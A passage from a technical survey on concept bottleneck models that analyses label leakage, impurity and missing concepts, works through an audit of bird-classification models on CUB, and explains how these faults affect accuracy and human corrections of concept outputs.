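- M2 had outputs for the first two concepts only, and the third was not annotated.
- M3 was like M2 but had a spare output without concept labels, which was meant to pick up the missing concept.

The table shows the AUC when each output serves directly as a score for each concept. Because the concepts are independent, a pure output would have an AUC of about 0.5 for every concept except its own.

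| Model | Output | First concept | Second concept | Third concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | First | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| | Second | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| | Third | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| M2 | First | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | Second | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| M3 | First | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| | Second | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| | Spare | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

**M2 has all three failures.** It predicted the label with an AUC of 0.999, while a network given the true values of the same two concepts reached 0.875. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The best available score is the number of concepts present. Half of the positive examples have both concepts, half of the negative examples have neither, and the rest of each group have one. A tie occurs only when both examples have one concept,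 which is ½ × ½ = ¼ of pairs, and every other pair is ranked correctly. The AUC for the true concepts is therefore 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

The shortfall from 1 to 0.875 is due to incompleteness, and the rise from 0.875 to 0.999 is due to leakage. (The paper also gives a maximum accuracy of about 83%, reasoning that the model knows two-thirds of what it needs and can guess the rest half the time. The correct ceiling is 75%, as shown earlier.)

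The AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74 for the third concept show that information about it leaked. Both are close to the maximum for an output that still ranks its own concept correctly. This maximum follows from pairing examples that have the third concept with examples that don't. In a quarter of these pairs, only the example with the third concept has the output's own concept, so the output ranks the pair correctly. In another quarter, only the example without the third concept has it, so the output ranks the pair wrongly. In the remaining half, the two examples match on the output's own concept, so the output can rank them by the third concept, and the AUC can reach at most 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. By the definitions used here, this is leakage and not impurity, because the third concept is not on M2's list. The AUCs of 0.66 and 0.64 between the two annotated concepts do show impurity.

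**M1 is impure although its concept set is complete.** Each of its outputs predicts the other outputs' concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. The AUCs for the first two concepts are almost the same in M2, so annotating the third concept would not have removed M2's impurity.

M1's impurity could itself be a by-product of label leakage. An output that ranks examples by its own concept and then by the label would have an AUC of 0.625 for each of the other concepts, which is close to M1's figures, so these AUCs alone can't show whether label leakage is the cause. A more direct test would compare only examples with the same label and the same value of the output's own concept. If the output still predicts another concept within such a group, it contains information about that concept beyond what the label reveals.

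**M3's spare output did not stop the leakage.** The two named outputs still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, lower than in M2 but well above 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from the spare output's AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 that it does not consistently align with the missing concept.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Training doesn't determine whether a high value of an unlabelled output means "present" or "absent", so an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. If the ± is a standard deviation, an average of 0.4 with a spread of 0.4 means that most runs were far from 0.5. Reversing the AUCs below 0.5 would give an average of roughly 0.85 to 0.9. So the spare output may have learned the missing concept in many runs, but backwards in some of them. The finding about the named outputs doesn't depend on this.

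### Removing concepts on purpose

Parisini and colleagues varied the suspected causes of leakage one at a time. They removed concepts from five datasets to test incompleteness. To test the label predictor, they kept every concept but changed the labelling rule in three artificial datasets so that a linear predictor could no longer fit it. They did not run the second test on CUB or the skin lesion data, where a linear predictor already gets nearly everything right.

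The table shows their ceilings, measured by training label predictors on the true concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Ceiling, all concepts | Ceiling, reduced set | Linear predictor, original rule | Linear predictor, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number data | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 68.7% |
| Drawn 2D shapes | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Rendered 3D shapes | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% | 100% | 85.9% |
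| CUB | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% | 100% | – |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% | 99.9% | – |

The ceiling for the reduced three-number data is above 75% because its numbers are mildly correlated, so the first two concepts agree more often.

They then trained models that pass on probabilities, at low, medium and high λ. They counted a comparison as an increase in leakage if CTL and ICL both rose with high statistical confidence, or if one rose and the other showed no clear change. By this rule, removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The scores are averages over the remaining concepts, so part of the change could come from which concepts were left, but this is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

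The linear predictor increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, but the formula printed for the three-number data doesn't explain the 68.7% ceiling. That formula makes the changed label 1 when the third concept is present along with at least one of the others. A linear predictor can fit this exactly by giving the concepts weights of 1, 1 and 2 and requiring a total of at least 3. It can't, however, fit the rules for the two image datasets, where at least four of the seven increases occurred.

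These experiments also suggest that retraining the model with a larger λ is an easy way to check for hidden incompleteness. With the reduced concept sets, label accuracy at low λ was about the same as with the full sets, but it dropped at high λ. Such a drop is not conclusive, because accuracy can also drop when no concept is missing. With the full three-number data, only three of five runs exceeded 90% accuracy at λ = 10.

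Comparing joint with independent training serves the same purpose. On CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga found that models which limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more label accuracy as the number of concepts fell.

However, leakage does not always make up for a missing concept, because the label predictor may be unable to use the leaked information. In the robot experiment in *Measuring What Matters*, the concept set with six foot shapes left out the new shapes that appeared only in testing. A concept embedding model still encoded whether those feet were pointy or flat. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's vectors, recovered this with 99% accuracy when trained on robots with the new feet. Probes trained on the familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The label predictor had also seen only familiar feet, so it made little use of the information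 that the first probe found. Even with every concept corrected, neither this model nor the other three designs outperformed an ordinary network.

### A missing concept or too simple a label predictor?

A missing concept and an overly simple label predictor both lower the measured ceiling and make leakage more likely, because the label predictor can't predict the label from the true concepts alone. Parisini and colleagues call the two problems "degenerate", meaning that they produce the same symptoms.

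Two small examples show how close the match can be. One is the majority task with a and b annotated and d missing. In the other, the annotators recorded a bird's sex, whether its wings are black and whether its tail is black. The three concepts are independent, and each splits the birds in half. The label is whether the wings are black for males and whether the tail is black for females. This concept set is complete, but logistic regression can't use it fully because sex only determines which of the other two concepts matters and isn't itself evidence for or against the label. When wings and tail disagree, which is half the time, logistic regression can only give a probability of 50%.

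Suppose that in each example the output for a or for the wings encodes the label as well as its own concept. If that output takes the four values used earlier (0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1), even a linear label predictor gets every case right.

| | Majority task, d missing | Wings or tail, depending on sex |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of logistic regression on true concepts | 75% | 75% |
| Its log loss | 0.5 bit | 0.5 bit |
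| Accuracy of the leaking model | 100% | 100% |
| Per-concept leakage of the leaking output | 0.811 bit | 0.811 bit |
| Accuracy of a decision tree on true concepts | 75% | 100% |
| Set-level leakage | 0.5 bit | 0 |

The first four results are identical. A decision tree separates the cases because it can check the bird's sex first and then look at the relevant part, whereas no predictor can recover d from a and b. Set-level leakage also separates them if the classifiers used to estimate it are flexible enough.

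This is why the ceiling test uses label predictors of increasing flexibility. If accuracy rises with flexibility until it matches that of an unrestricted model, the linear predictor was the problem. If accuracy levels off below that, a concept is probably missing, although noisy annotations can have the same effect.

Both problems can occur together. Suppose logistic regression reaches 75% accuracy, boosted trees 90% and an unrestricted model 100%. The simple predictor accounts for 15 points of the shortfall and the concept set for up to 10. A more flexible label predictor would recover the 15 points but is harder to read. Alternatively, one can keep the linear predictor and add a combined concept such as "male with black wings", which people can still check.

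### Do leakage and purity rank models differently?

If a model scores badly on only one of leakage and impurity, the two are different faults. *CBM-Bench* scores six models on both, using CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part (photographs with 89 part concepts for 20 classes). Three of the models use hard concepts: an autoregressive model, which predicts concepts one after another, and two versions of a stochastic model. The other three use soft concepts: a standard concept bottleneck model, a concept embedding model and the penalised model of Almudévar and colleagues.

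On all three datasets, the hard models as a group had higher purity and almost no measured leakage, while the soft models had lower purity and leaked more. This doesn't show that one fault causes the other, because the soft models' graded outputs have room for both kinds of extra information, and rounding removes much of both.

The scores do diverge in two other comparisons:

- **Across datasets.** The hard models had lower purity on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB, yet their leakage stayed near zero. *CBM-Bench* attributes the lower purity to the part annotations. As noted earlier, low purity on this score need not mean that the outputs are impure.
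- **Across concept weights.** When the weight on the concept loss rose from 0.001 to 1, the soft models' leakage on CUB hardly changed, but their purity improved slightly. On PartImageNet, leakage fell steadily as the weight increased.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the scores to diverge. Parisini and colleagues argue that models that learn how concepts occur together may have much less impurity, but can still leak label information if they pass on soft concepts and are trained jointly or sequentially. Their rule for comparing models cannot rank them when one score rises and the other falls, although the separate scores are most informative in that case.

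*CBM-Bench* is less convincing when it suggests that near-perfect concept accuracy limits leakage. The soft models on PartImageNet also had near-perfect concept accuracy but far exceeded the ceiling. *CBM-Bench* also adds leakage, impurity and poor localisation into a single "intervention risk". If localisation is equal, a model with a CTL of 0.3 and a purity of 0.5 has the same risk as one with a CTL of 0.1 and a purity of 0.3, though the two may need different repairs.

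### From test results to a diagnosis

It makes sense to add a missing concept or fix an unsuitable label predictor before treating leakage or impurity. Some of the leakage may disappear after retraining, and what remains must have another cause.

In the table below, "ceiling" always means the ceiling measured with a flexible predictor. The last six rows are ambiguous until someone carries out the next step.

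| Test results | Diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling well below the unrestricted model; the model doesn't beat the ceiling; both kinds of leakage near zero | Incompleteness alone | Annotate more concepts |
| Ceiling low; the model beats it, but not after rounding and retraining the label predictor | Incompleteness hidden by leakage | Annotate what is missing or give it a separate route, then retest |
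| The same, and the outputs are impure | All three failures, as in M2 | Complete the concept set, then retest for impurity |
| Ceiling as high as the unrestricted model; CTL clearly above zero; outputs not impure | Leakage with a complete concept set | Change the training or the form of the outputs |
| Outputs impure; CTL and set-level leakage near zero | Impurity alone | Reduce the dependence between outputs beyond that between the true concepts |
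| Linear predictor does poorly on true concepts; flexible predictor matches the unrestricted model | Label predictor too simple, which may also explain any leakage | Change the predictor or add combined concepts, then retest |
| Linear predictor below the flexible one, and the flexible one below the unrestricted model | Label predictor too simple and concept set incomplete | Repair both, then retest |
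| Ceiling low; ICL above zero; outputs not impure | Several outputs probably share a missing concept, which is leakage | Annotate suspected concepts on a sample and test whether the outputs predict them |
| Concept set complete; CTL above zero; outputs impure | Leakage and impurity, or one as a by-product of the other, as in M1 | Repeat the purity test among examples with the same label and the same value of the output's own concept |
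| The model beats the ceiling; concept annotations are noisy | Leakage, or a model more accurate than the annotators | Re-annotate a sample and measure both accuracies again |
| Accuracy falls after rounding, but the model doesn't beat the ceiling | Leakage, or loss of legitimate uncertainty | Estimate set-level leakage, and CTL if the concept set is complete |
| Outputs not impure, but two concepts always occur together | One output may be copying the other | Mask the relevant parts, or find examples with only one of the concepts |
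| Named outputs show no leakage, but the model beats the ceiling | Possibly a side channel or another direct route from the input | Retrain the label predictor on the named outputs alone |

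## A worked audit of bird classification models

Most of the tests so far compare a model with its concept labels, so a different set of labels can change the diagnosis. CUB, for example, has two sets of labels, and is complete under one and incomplete under the other. Espinosa Zarlenga describes its 112 concepts as complete by construction. Saralajew and colleagues, who audited a standard concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model on CUB, describe the dataset as incomplete.

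### Two sets of labels for the same photographs

The per-image labels are the crowdworkers' original annotations, each with a certainty rating from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Koh and colleagues derived the species-level labels from these annotations by majority vote.

Keeping only the annotations with the highest certainty, about 55% of the total, raises agreement between the two sets from about 82% to just 84%. Crowdworkers' uncertainty is therefore not the main cause of the mismatch. Saralajew and colleagues name three sources of disagreement. A body part may be hidden in a photograph, the majority vote erases differences within a species, such as between males and females, and crowdworkers make mistakes, such as describing the body and tail when only the head is in the picture.

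They treat hidden parts as a main cause of the disagreements, but the direction of those disagreements suggests otherwise. In about 65% of them, the crowdworker marked a concept as present and the species-level label marks it as absent, whereas a hidden part would normally cause the reverse.

A species-level label can mark an attribute as present even when the relevant body part is hidden in the photograph. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) found in *SUB* that, for 17 attributes, the crowdworker agreed with species-level labels of "present" only 57.5% of the time. The user study in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used only photographs that clearly showed every relevant body part, because participants could not otherwise have checked the model's concepts.

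### Why CUB is both complete and incomplete

In this example, the choice of labels changes the diagnosis. Suppose half the photographs show species A and half show species B, and the only concept is "white throat". Crowdworkers marked a white throat in 60% of the photographs of A and 30% of those of B, so the majority vote gives A the label 1 and B the label 0. A model identifies the species perfectly from the whole bird and outputs that species' label for "white throat".

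| | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from the true concept label | 100% | 65% |
| Incompleteness | 0 | 0.93 bit |
| Concept accuracy of the model | 100% | 65% |
| Leakage, per-concept and set-level | 0 | 0.93 bit |

Both columns use the same model and photographs but different concept labels. With species-level labels, the concept identifies the species, so the photograph adds no further information about it. When each image is labelled separately, the concept is only weak evidence about the species, and any other information the model encodes about the species counts as leakage.

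CUB works the same way with 200 species. With species-level labels, incompleteness is zero because each species has its own list of concepts. With per-image labels, Saralajew and colleagues measured an accuracy ceiling of 37.5%, with a small neural network, whereas published models commonly exceed 70%.

They call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band", not a strict ceiling. The annotations are noisy, and a yes-or-no answer omits gradations that a network may detect in the photograph. The standard split also has only about 24 training photographs per species, so more data might raise the figure. Even so, 37.5% is far enough below 70% to justify looking for the source of the extra accuracy.

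Rounding the concept outputs would not remove the leakage. Telling 200 species apart takes only 7.64 bits, and 112 yes-or-no values can hold far more than that. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the concept embedding model's scores and found the species whose list of concept values was closest. On average, the closest list differed in only 3.9 of the 112 values, and it belonged to the right species 70.5% of the time.

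Species-level labels also make high concept accuracy hard to interpret. A model that always matched the crowdworkers would score only 82% against these labels, but the audited models scored about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species instead of what is visible. This claim is too strong, because some of the disagreements are crowdworkers' mistakes, and a model that used the right part of the image would match the species-level label in those cases.

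The two models trained on per-image labels agreed with about 80% of those labels but 84% of the species-level labels, which they weren't trained on. They may have averaged out the crowdworkers' errors or recognised the species, so training on per-image labels doesn't resolve the question either.

### Three gaps

The next step was to find out whether the models' predictions really depend on the concept scores, the numbers that a user sees. In a concept embedding model, a score is only a summary of the vector that the label predictor receives. Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the species from the scores, the rounded scores and the vectors, and defined three gaps:

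bypass gap = the model's own accuracy − accuracy from the scores

encoding gap = accuracy from the scores − accuracy from the rounded scores

embedding gap = accuracy from the vectors − accuracy from the scores

All accuracies in the table are percentages, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Concept labels | Own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | From vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
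|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Species-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Standard, joint | Species-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Concept embedding | Per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| Standard, joint | Per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |

**The bypass and embedding gaps** of the concept embedding model point to leakage that a user cannot see. The model's vectors contain species information that its scores lack, and a probe on the vectors is nearly as accurate as the model. With per-image labels, accuracy from the vectors is also 31 points above the 37.5% reference, which indicates set-level leakage unless the model predicts concepts much more accurately than the crowdworkers labeled them.

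The standard model's bypass gap more likely comes from a difference in training than from a real bypass, because the model's label predictor receives only the concept outputs and cannot bypass them. Saralajew and colleagues first read the gap as a sign of "non-concept pathways", but they also point out that the label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards.

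**The encoding gap** is the rounding test described earlier. With species-level labels the gap is almost zero, but the scores still contain species information, since the rounded scores alone give nearly 70% accuracy. With per-image labels, rounding lowers the concept embedding model's accuracy by 13.5 points, because of leakage, lost uncertainty or both. The standard model's rounded scores still reach 52.1% accuracy, well above the reference, so a hard version of this model could leak too.

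### Four ways for species information to enter the scores

Species information can also be in the scores themselves. Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that let it in:

- The receptive field is the area of the picture that can affect one feature. In an ordinary network it covers most or all of the bird, so a score for wing colour can depend on the head or the background.
- When all concepts share one feature vector, training favours features that help with many concepts at once, and several scores may rise together.
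- A concept score is usually the length of the feature vector, times the length of the concept's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle shows how well the features match that concept, but a longer feature vector can raise many scores at once.
- Joint training lets the label loss shape the concept scores.

Saralajew and colleagues studied vector length in a separate experiment on a standard model. The two vector lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 barely changed concept accuracy (82.8% to 81.6%) but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. They conclude that length carries species information, but the drop may be specific to that model. In their main experiment, scores based only on the angle gave 65% species accuracy even with a shared feature vector.

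The main experiment varied the other three choices. Every version scored concepts by angle alone and trained on species-level labels. The researchers then froze the scores and trained a linear probe to predict the species from the scores alone. ResNet50 is an ordinary image network, while BagNet computes each feature from a small square patch. In BagNet-33, each patch is 33 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide.

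| Network | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate per concept | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% | 60.6% |
| BagNet-33 | Separate per concept | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
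| BagNet-33 | Separate per concept | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| BagNet-17 | Separate per concept | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| BagNet-9 | Separate per concept | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% | 12.6% |

Patch size had the largest effect. Going from the whole picture to 33-pixel patches cut species accuracy from 72% to 43%. The lost accuracy was not leakage relative to the species-level labels, because a model that reproduces a species' concept list perfectly also identifies the species perfectly. The result suggests that ResNet50 reproduced the lists partly by using areas of the picture outside the relevant body part. But small patches also remove legitimate evidence about shapes and patterns, and the average number of wrong concepts per picture rose from about 5 to 11. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network may change more than its receptive field.

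**Joint training gives the clearest evidence of leakage.** With it, the concept scores predicted species more accurately (55%, up from 43%) even though they described the bird less accurately (71%, down from 90%).

Sharing features lowered both accuracies, the opposite of the suspected effect. When only the angle between the feature vector and a concept's weight vector counts, one feature vector can match two concepts well only if their weight vectors are similar, so different concepts in the same patch compete. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that sharing lets in species information.

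BagNet-33 with separate features and no joint training is the most restricted version that still predicts concepts reliably. Its species accuracy is 43%, or 25% when trained on per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues describe these results as close to the 37.5% reference, but the agreement is loose because they don't specify how close a result must be.

The same model's species accuracy rose from 42.8% to 46.0% when the researchers rounded its scores. Rounding cannot add information, so the linear probe must have missed something in the unrounded scores. All three gaps therefore measure only the information a linear probe can use, which may be less than the information present.

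### Where the model looks

Because BagNet-33 computes each feature from one patch, the researchers could trace every concept score to the patch that produced it. They counted a score as correctly located if the centre of this patch was within about 34 pixels of the body part's position as marked in CUB. They used only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted.

| Body part | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
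|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts for the body, wings and tail. The head is good evidence of the species, and the species determines every species-level label. Per-image labels made this less common, but the model still rarely used the tail or legs to predict concepts for those parts.

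Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in ordinary networks in an older benchmark, *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They tested standard concept bottleneck models built on eight networks, which located only 12% to 26% of concepts correctly. They had to estimate which parts of an image each network used, which is less reliable than tracing a patch. In one photograph, however, removing the bird's head lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%. Their redesigned model located between 42% and 71% of concepts correctly and was at least as accurate as the standard models, so good predictions do not require poor localisation.

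Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the body part that each concept describes. In the BagNet-33 model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the concept's score fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area. But the drop was 0.755 for head concepts and only 0.135 for the rest, as one would expect if the model often uses the head to score concepts about other parts.

In the concept embedding model, scores dropped by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring an unrelated body part had almost the same effect. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The vectors evidently responded to the blur far more than the scores did, which fits the model's bypass gap. Someone reading the scores would not have learned why the prediction changed.

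### Wrong evidence is a fourth failure

A model can read a concept from the wrong part of the picture without leakage, impurity or incompleteness. The model in the white-throat example had no leakage under species-level labels, and its concept accuracy was perfect. A model that did the same for all 112 concepts would also have no impurity, because its outputs would equal the labels, yet it would never need to use the throat region of an image. Raman and colleagues also distinguish this problem from leakage, and point out that it can occur even in data with no misleading correlations.

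One way to expose it is to show the model a bird that differs from the rest of its species. Bader and colleagues generated 38,400 realistic pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. An independently trained concept bottleneck model detected it in 40.8% of cases and still reported the old attribute in 48.4%. The best-performing model, a concept embedding model, detected the new attribute in 45.7% of cases.

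Training on per-image labels did not solve this. With those labels, the independent model reported the old attribute less often (26.4%), but it also detected the new one less often (32.8%). Some of these errors may occur because the pictures are computer-generated, but that alone would not explain why models so often report an attribute that is no longer there. It would be explained if the models identified the species and then predicted its usual attributes.

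The audit does not directly test for impurity. If several outputs depend on the same view of the bird's head, they probably carry more information about one another than the true per-image concepts do. A purity matrix could check this if its baseline used per-image labels, but species-level labels would hide the effect.

Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions either, but they explain why concept scores based on the wrong evidence could undermine them. If the score for "curved beak" depends on other signs of the species, the label predictor learns to treat the score as evidence of the species. A person who then corrects the score by looking at the beak supplies a number with a different meaning from the one the label predictor learned.

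## Which failure harms accuracy, interventions and explanations

Advocates of concept bottleneck models promise accuracy, useful corrections and readable explanations. Leakage, impurity and incompleteness affect these differently. Leakage usually raises accuracy but harms corrections and explanations, so a developer who compares models by accuracy alone will tend to pick one that leaks.

### Accuracy with fewer concepts

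Incompleteness limits the accuracy of any model that doesn't leak. In the majority example with only a and b annotated, the limit is 75%, and a model can exceed it only if an output also encodes d. Leakage can therefore make up for a missing concept, but impurity alone can't.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) trained several designs on the full CUB concept set and on a random quarter of its concept groups (22 concepts). It did the same with AwA2, a set of animal photographs in 50 classes, using either 85 concepts or 9. The table gives label accuracy in percent.

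| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Standard, joint | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| Standard with a side channel | 73.7 | 72.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| Concept embedding | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |

The standard model, which passes on one probability per concept, lost 14.5 points on the birds and 11.2 on the animals. The last two designs lost about two points at most. One has a side channel that carries label information around the named concepts, and the other uses concept vectors that can also hold that information.

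A standard model can also leak, so how much accuracy it loses depends on how it was trained. Independent training leaves the least room for leakage. With 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained model reached only 47.6% accuracy, about nine points below the joint model in the table.

That is far below the 83.6% ceiling Parisini and colleagues measured for the same 22 concepts. The missing concepts therefore directly explain only about 16 of the 52 points by which the independent model falls short of perfect accuracy. Most of the other 36 probably come from mistakes in predicting the 22 concepts. Removing concepts also makes these mistakes more harmful. With all 112, two species usually differ in several concepts, so a single mistake rarely turns one species into another, but with 22 it does so more easily.

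The leakier models also stayed below 83.6%. The embedding model was 27 points more accurate than the independent one, but comparing its accuracy with the ceiling would not have revealed any leakage.

When the concept set is complete, leakage is a convenient way to reach high accuracy, but not the only way. Havasi and colleagues measured how often each of their models got all 112 CUB concepts right at once and how often it got the species right.

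| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Sequential training raised species accuracy by 1.1 points over independent training, and joint training raised it by up to 9.9, so most of the gain came from letting the label loss shape the concept outputs. The autoregressive model, which passes on only zeros and ones, came within one point of the best leaky model's accuracy and predicted every concept correctly far more often.

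### What a correction does

The majority example also shows how a correction can go wrong. Suppose the annotators again recorded only a and b, and the output for a is 0.9 when a and d are both 1, 0.7 when only a is 1, 0.3 when only d is 1, and 0.1 when neither is. The label predictor has learned these four values and treats any other number as the nearest of them. If the output for b is exact, the predictor gets every label right.

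Now somebody confirms that a is 1 by overwriting its output with 1. The label predictor treats 1 like 0.9, so it predicts the label as if d were 1 too. If the person enters 0, it predicts the label as if d were 0. Two of its three bits now equal a, so it always predicts a. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 75%, even though every concept prediction was right before the correction.

A leak can do more damage when the concept set is complete. Suppose d now has an exact output, but the output for a encodes both a and the label, and the label predictor uses only that output. If 0.9 means that a and the label are both 1, and 0.1 that both are 0, overwriting the output with the true value of a again makes the model predict a, and accuracy is 75%. But the model might instead use 0.9 for "a is 1 and the label is 0" and 0.1 for "a is 0 and the label is 1". Overwriting then makes it predict the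 opposite of a, and accuracy falls to 25%. The concept loss slightly favours the first encoding, because a and the label usually agree, but it doesn't rule out the second.

Impurity can instead make interventions fail or lower accuracy. Suppose all three bits have outputs, and the model misreads b on a random 10% of photographs. It puts its reading of b in both b's own output and a's output, and the label predictor takes b from a's output. Accuracy is 95%, because b affects the majority only when a and d disagree. Correcting b's own output leaves accuracy at 95%. Correcting a's output erases the reading of b and lowers accuracy to 75%. If the label predictor took b from b's own output instead, correcting b would raise accuracy to 100% and the impurity would do no harm.

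Incompleteness alone limits how much corrections can improve accuracy but doesn't make them reduce it. Suppose the only outputs are for a and b, neither encodes anything else, and the label predictor follows a when they disagree. If the output for a is wrong on 10% of photographs, accuracy is 70%, and correcting a raises it to 75%.

| Annotated | a's output encodes | Accuracy before | After correcting b | After correcting everything |
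|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a only, wrong 10% of the time | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| a, b | a and d | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| a, b, d | a and the label, first arrangement | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| a, b, d | a and the label, second arrangement | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| a, b, d | a and a faulty reading of b | 95% | 95% | 75% |

In the last four rows, the damage comes from overwriting a concept that the model had already predicted correctly. People who overwrite only mistakes would avoid some of this damage. Simulated interventions usually replace whichever concepts the researchers select, right or wrong, so they may overestimate the damage these people would see.

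The damage also depends on which concept someone corrects. Parisini and colleagues suggest using each concept's leakage score to judge the risk of correcting it. In one pair of their models, trained on drawn 2D shapes, one concept leaked about equally in both models, while other concepts leaked by very different amounts. They did not test whether correcting the leakiest concepts does the most harm.

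### Do leakage and impurity scores predict the damage?

Parisini and colleagues compared two scores, CTL and ICL, with intervention loss, the accuracy lost when every concept is corrected. CTL is their score for label leakage, and ICL is a rough stand-in for impurity. The table gives the correlations for five datasets, three of them in two versions. Asterisks mark correlations that were not significant at the 5% level.

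| Dataset | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Three-number data, mildly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Three-number data, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51* |
| Drawn 2D shapes, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Drawn 2D shapes, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48* |
| Rendered 3D shapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Rendered 3D shapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 |
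| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41* |

CTL's correlation was significant in all eight settings and higher than ICL's in seven. ICL's was significant in five. Parisini and colleagues conclude that label leakage is the main cause of poor interpretability and that leakage between concepts is usually secondary.

These correlations can't establish the ranking, though it is plausible. The models in each setting differed in λ and in whether they passed on probabilities or logits. Weaker concept supervision increases both kinds of extra information, so each score partly reflects the other. A fairer comparison would hold one score fixed while the other varied.

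Intervention loss is also a poor test of partial corrections, because it is measured after correcting every concept. In the impurity example, it doesn't show that correcting only b brings no benefit. Most people would correct a few concepts at a time, which is when copies of a concept in other outputs matter most.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied impurity more directly in their 2023 work on purity scores. They trained two models on drawn 2D shapes with independent concepts, where one model passed on probabilities and the other passed on logits. The models had fairly similar concept and label accuracy, but the logit model had higher impurity scores. As the researchers corrected randomly chosen concepts, the probability model became more accurate and the logit model became much less accurate.

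Because a logit has no exact value for "true", the difference might have come from the correction method. To check this, the researchers trained two logit models with label predictors of different sizes. The one with the smaller label predictor had higher impurity scores, and its accuracy fell when they corrected its concepts.

The follow-up makes the method of correction a less likely explanation, but it doesn't separate impurity from leakage. In this dataset the concepts determine the label, so an output that leaks the label usually scores as impure too. A small label predictor also encourages leakage. The experiment shows that impurity scores can predict failed corrections, but not that impurity causes the failures.

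### Complete and incomplete concept sets

Leakage harms interventions more when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the same leaky designs on CUB with 22 concepts and with all 112, then corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts.

With 22 concepts, concept embedding models, probabilistic models and models with a small side channel improved about as much as an independently trained model, or more. Three other designs gained nothing or got worse: a joint model that passed on logits, a model with a side channel of 500 unnamed outputs, and a concept embedding model trained without corrections.

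With all 112 concepts, all of these models improved, but the three problem designs still gained less than the independent model, and the embedding model without practice gained very little. Missing concepts therefore seem to eliminate a response to corrections that is already weak.

The majority example suggests why this happens to the logit model. If d is missing from the concept set, the output for a holds the model's only information about d, and overwriting that output erases it. The label predictor would still have this information after the overwrite if d had its own output and the predictor used it.

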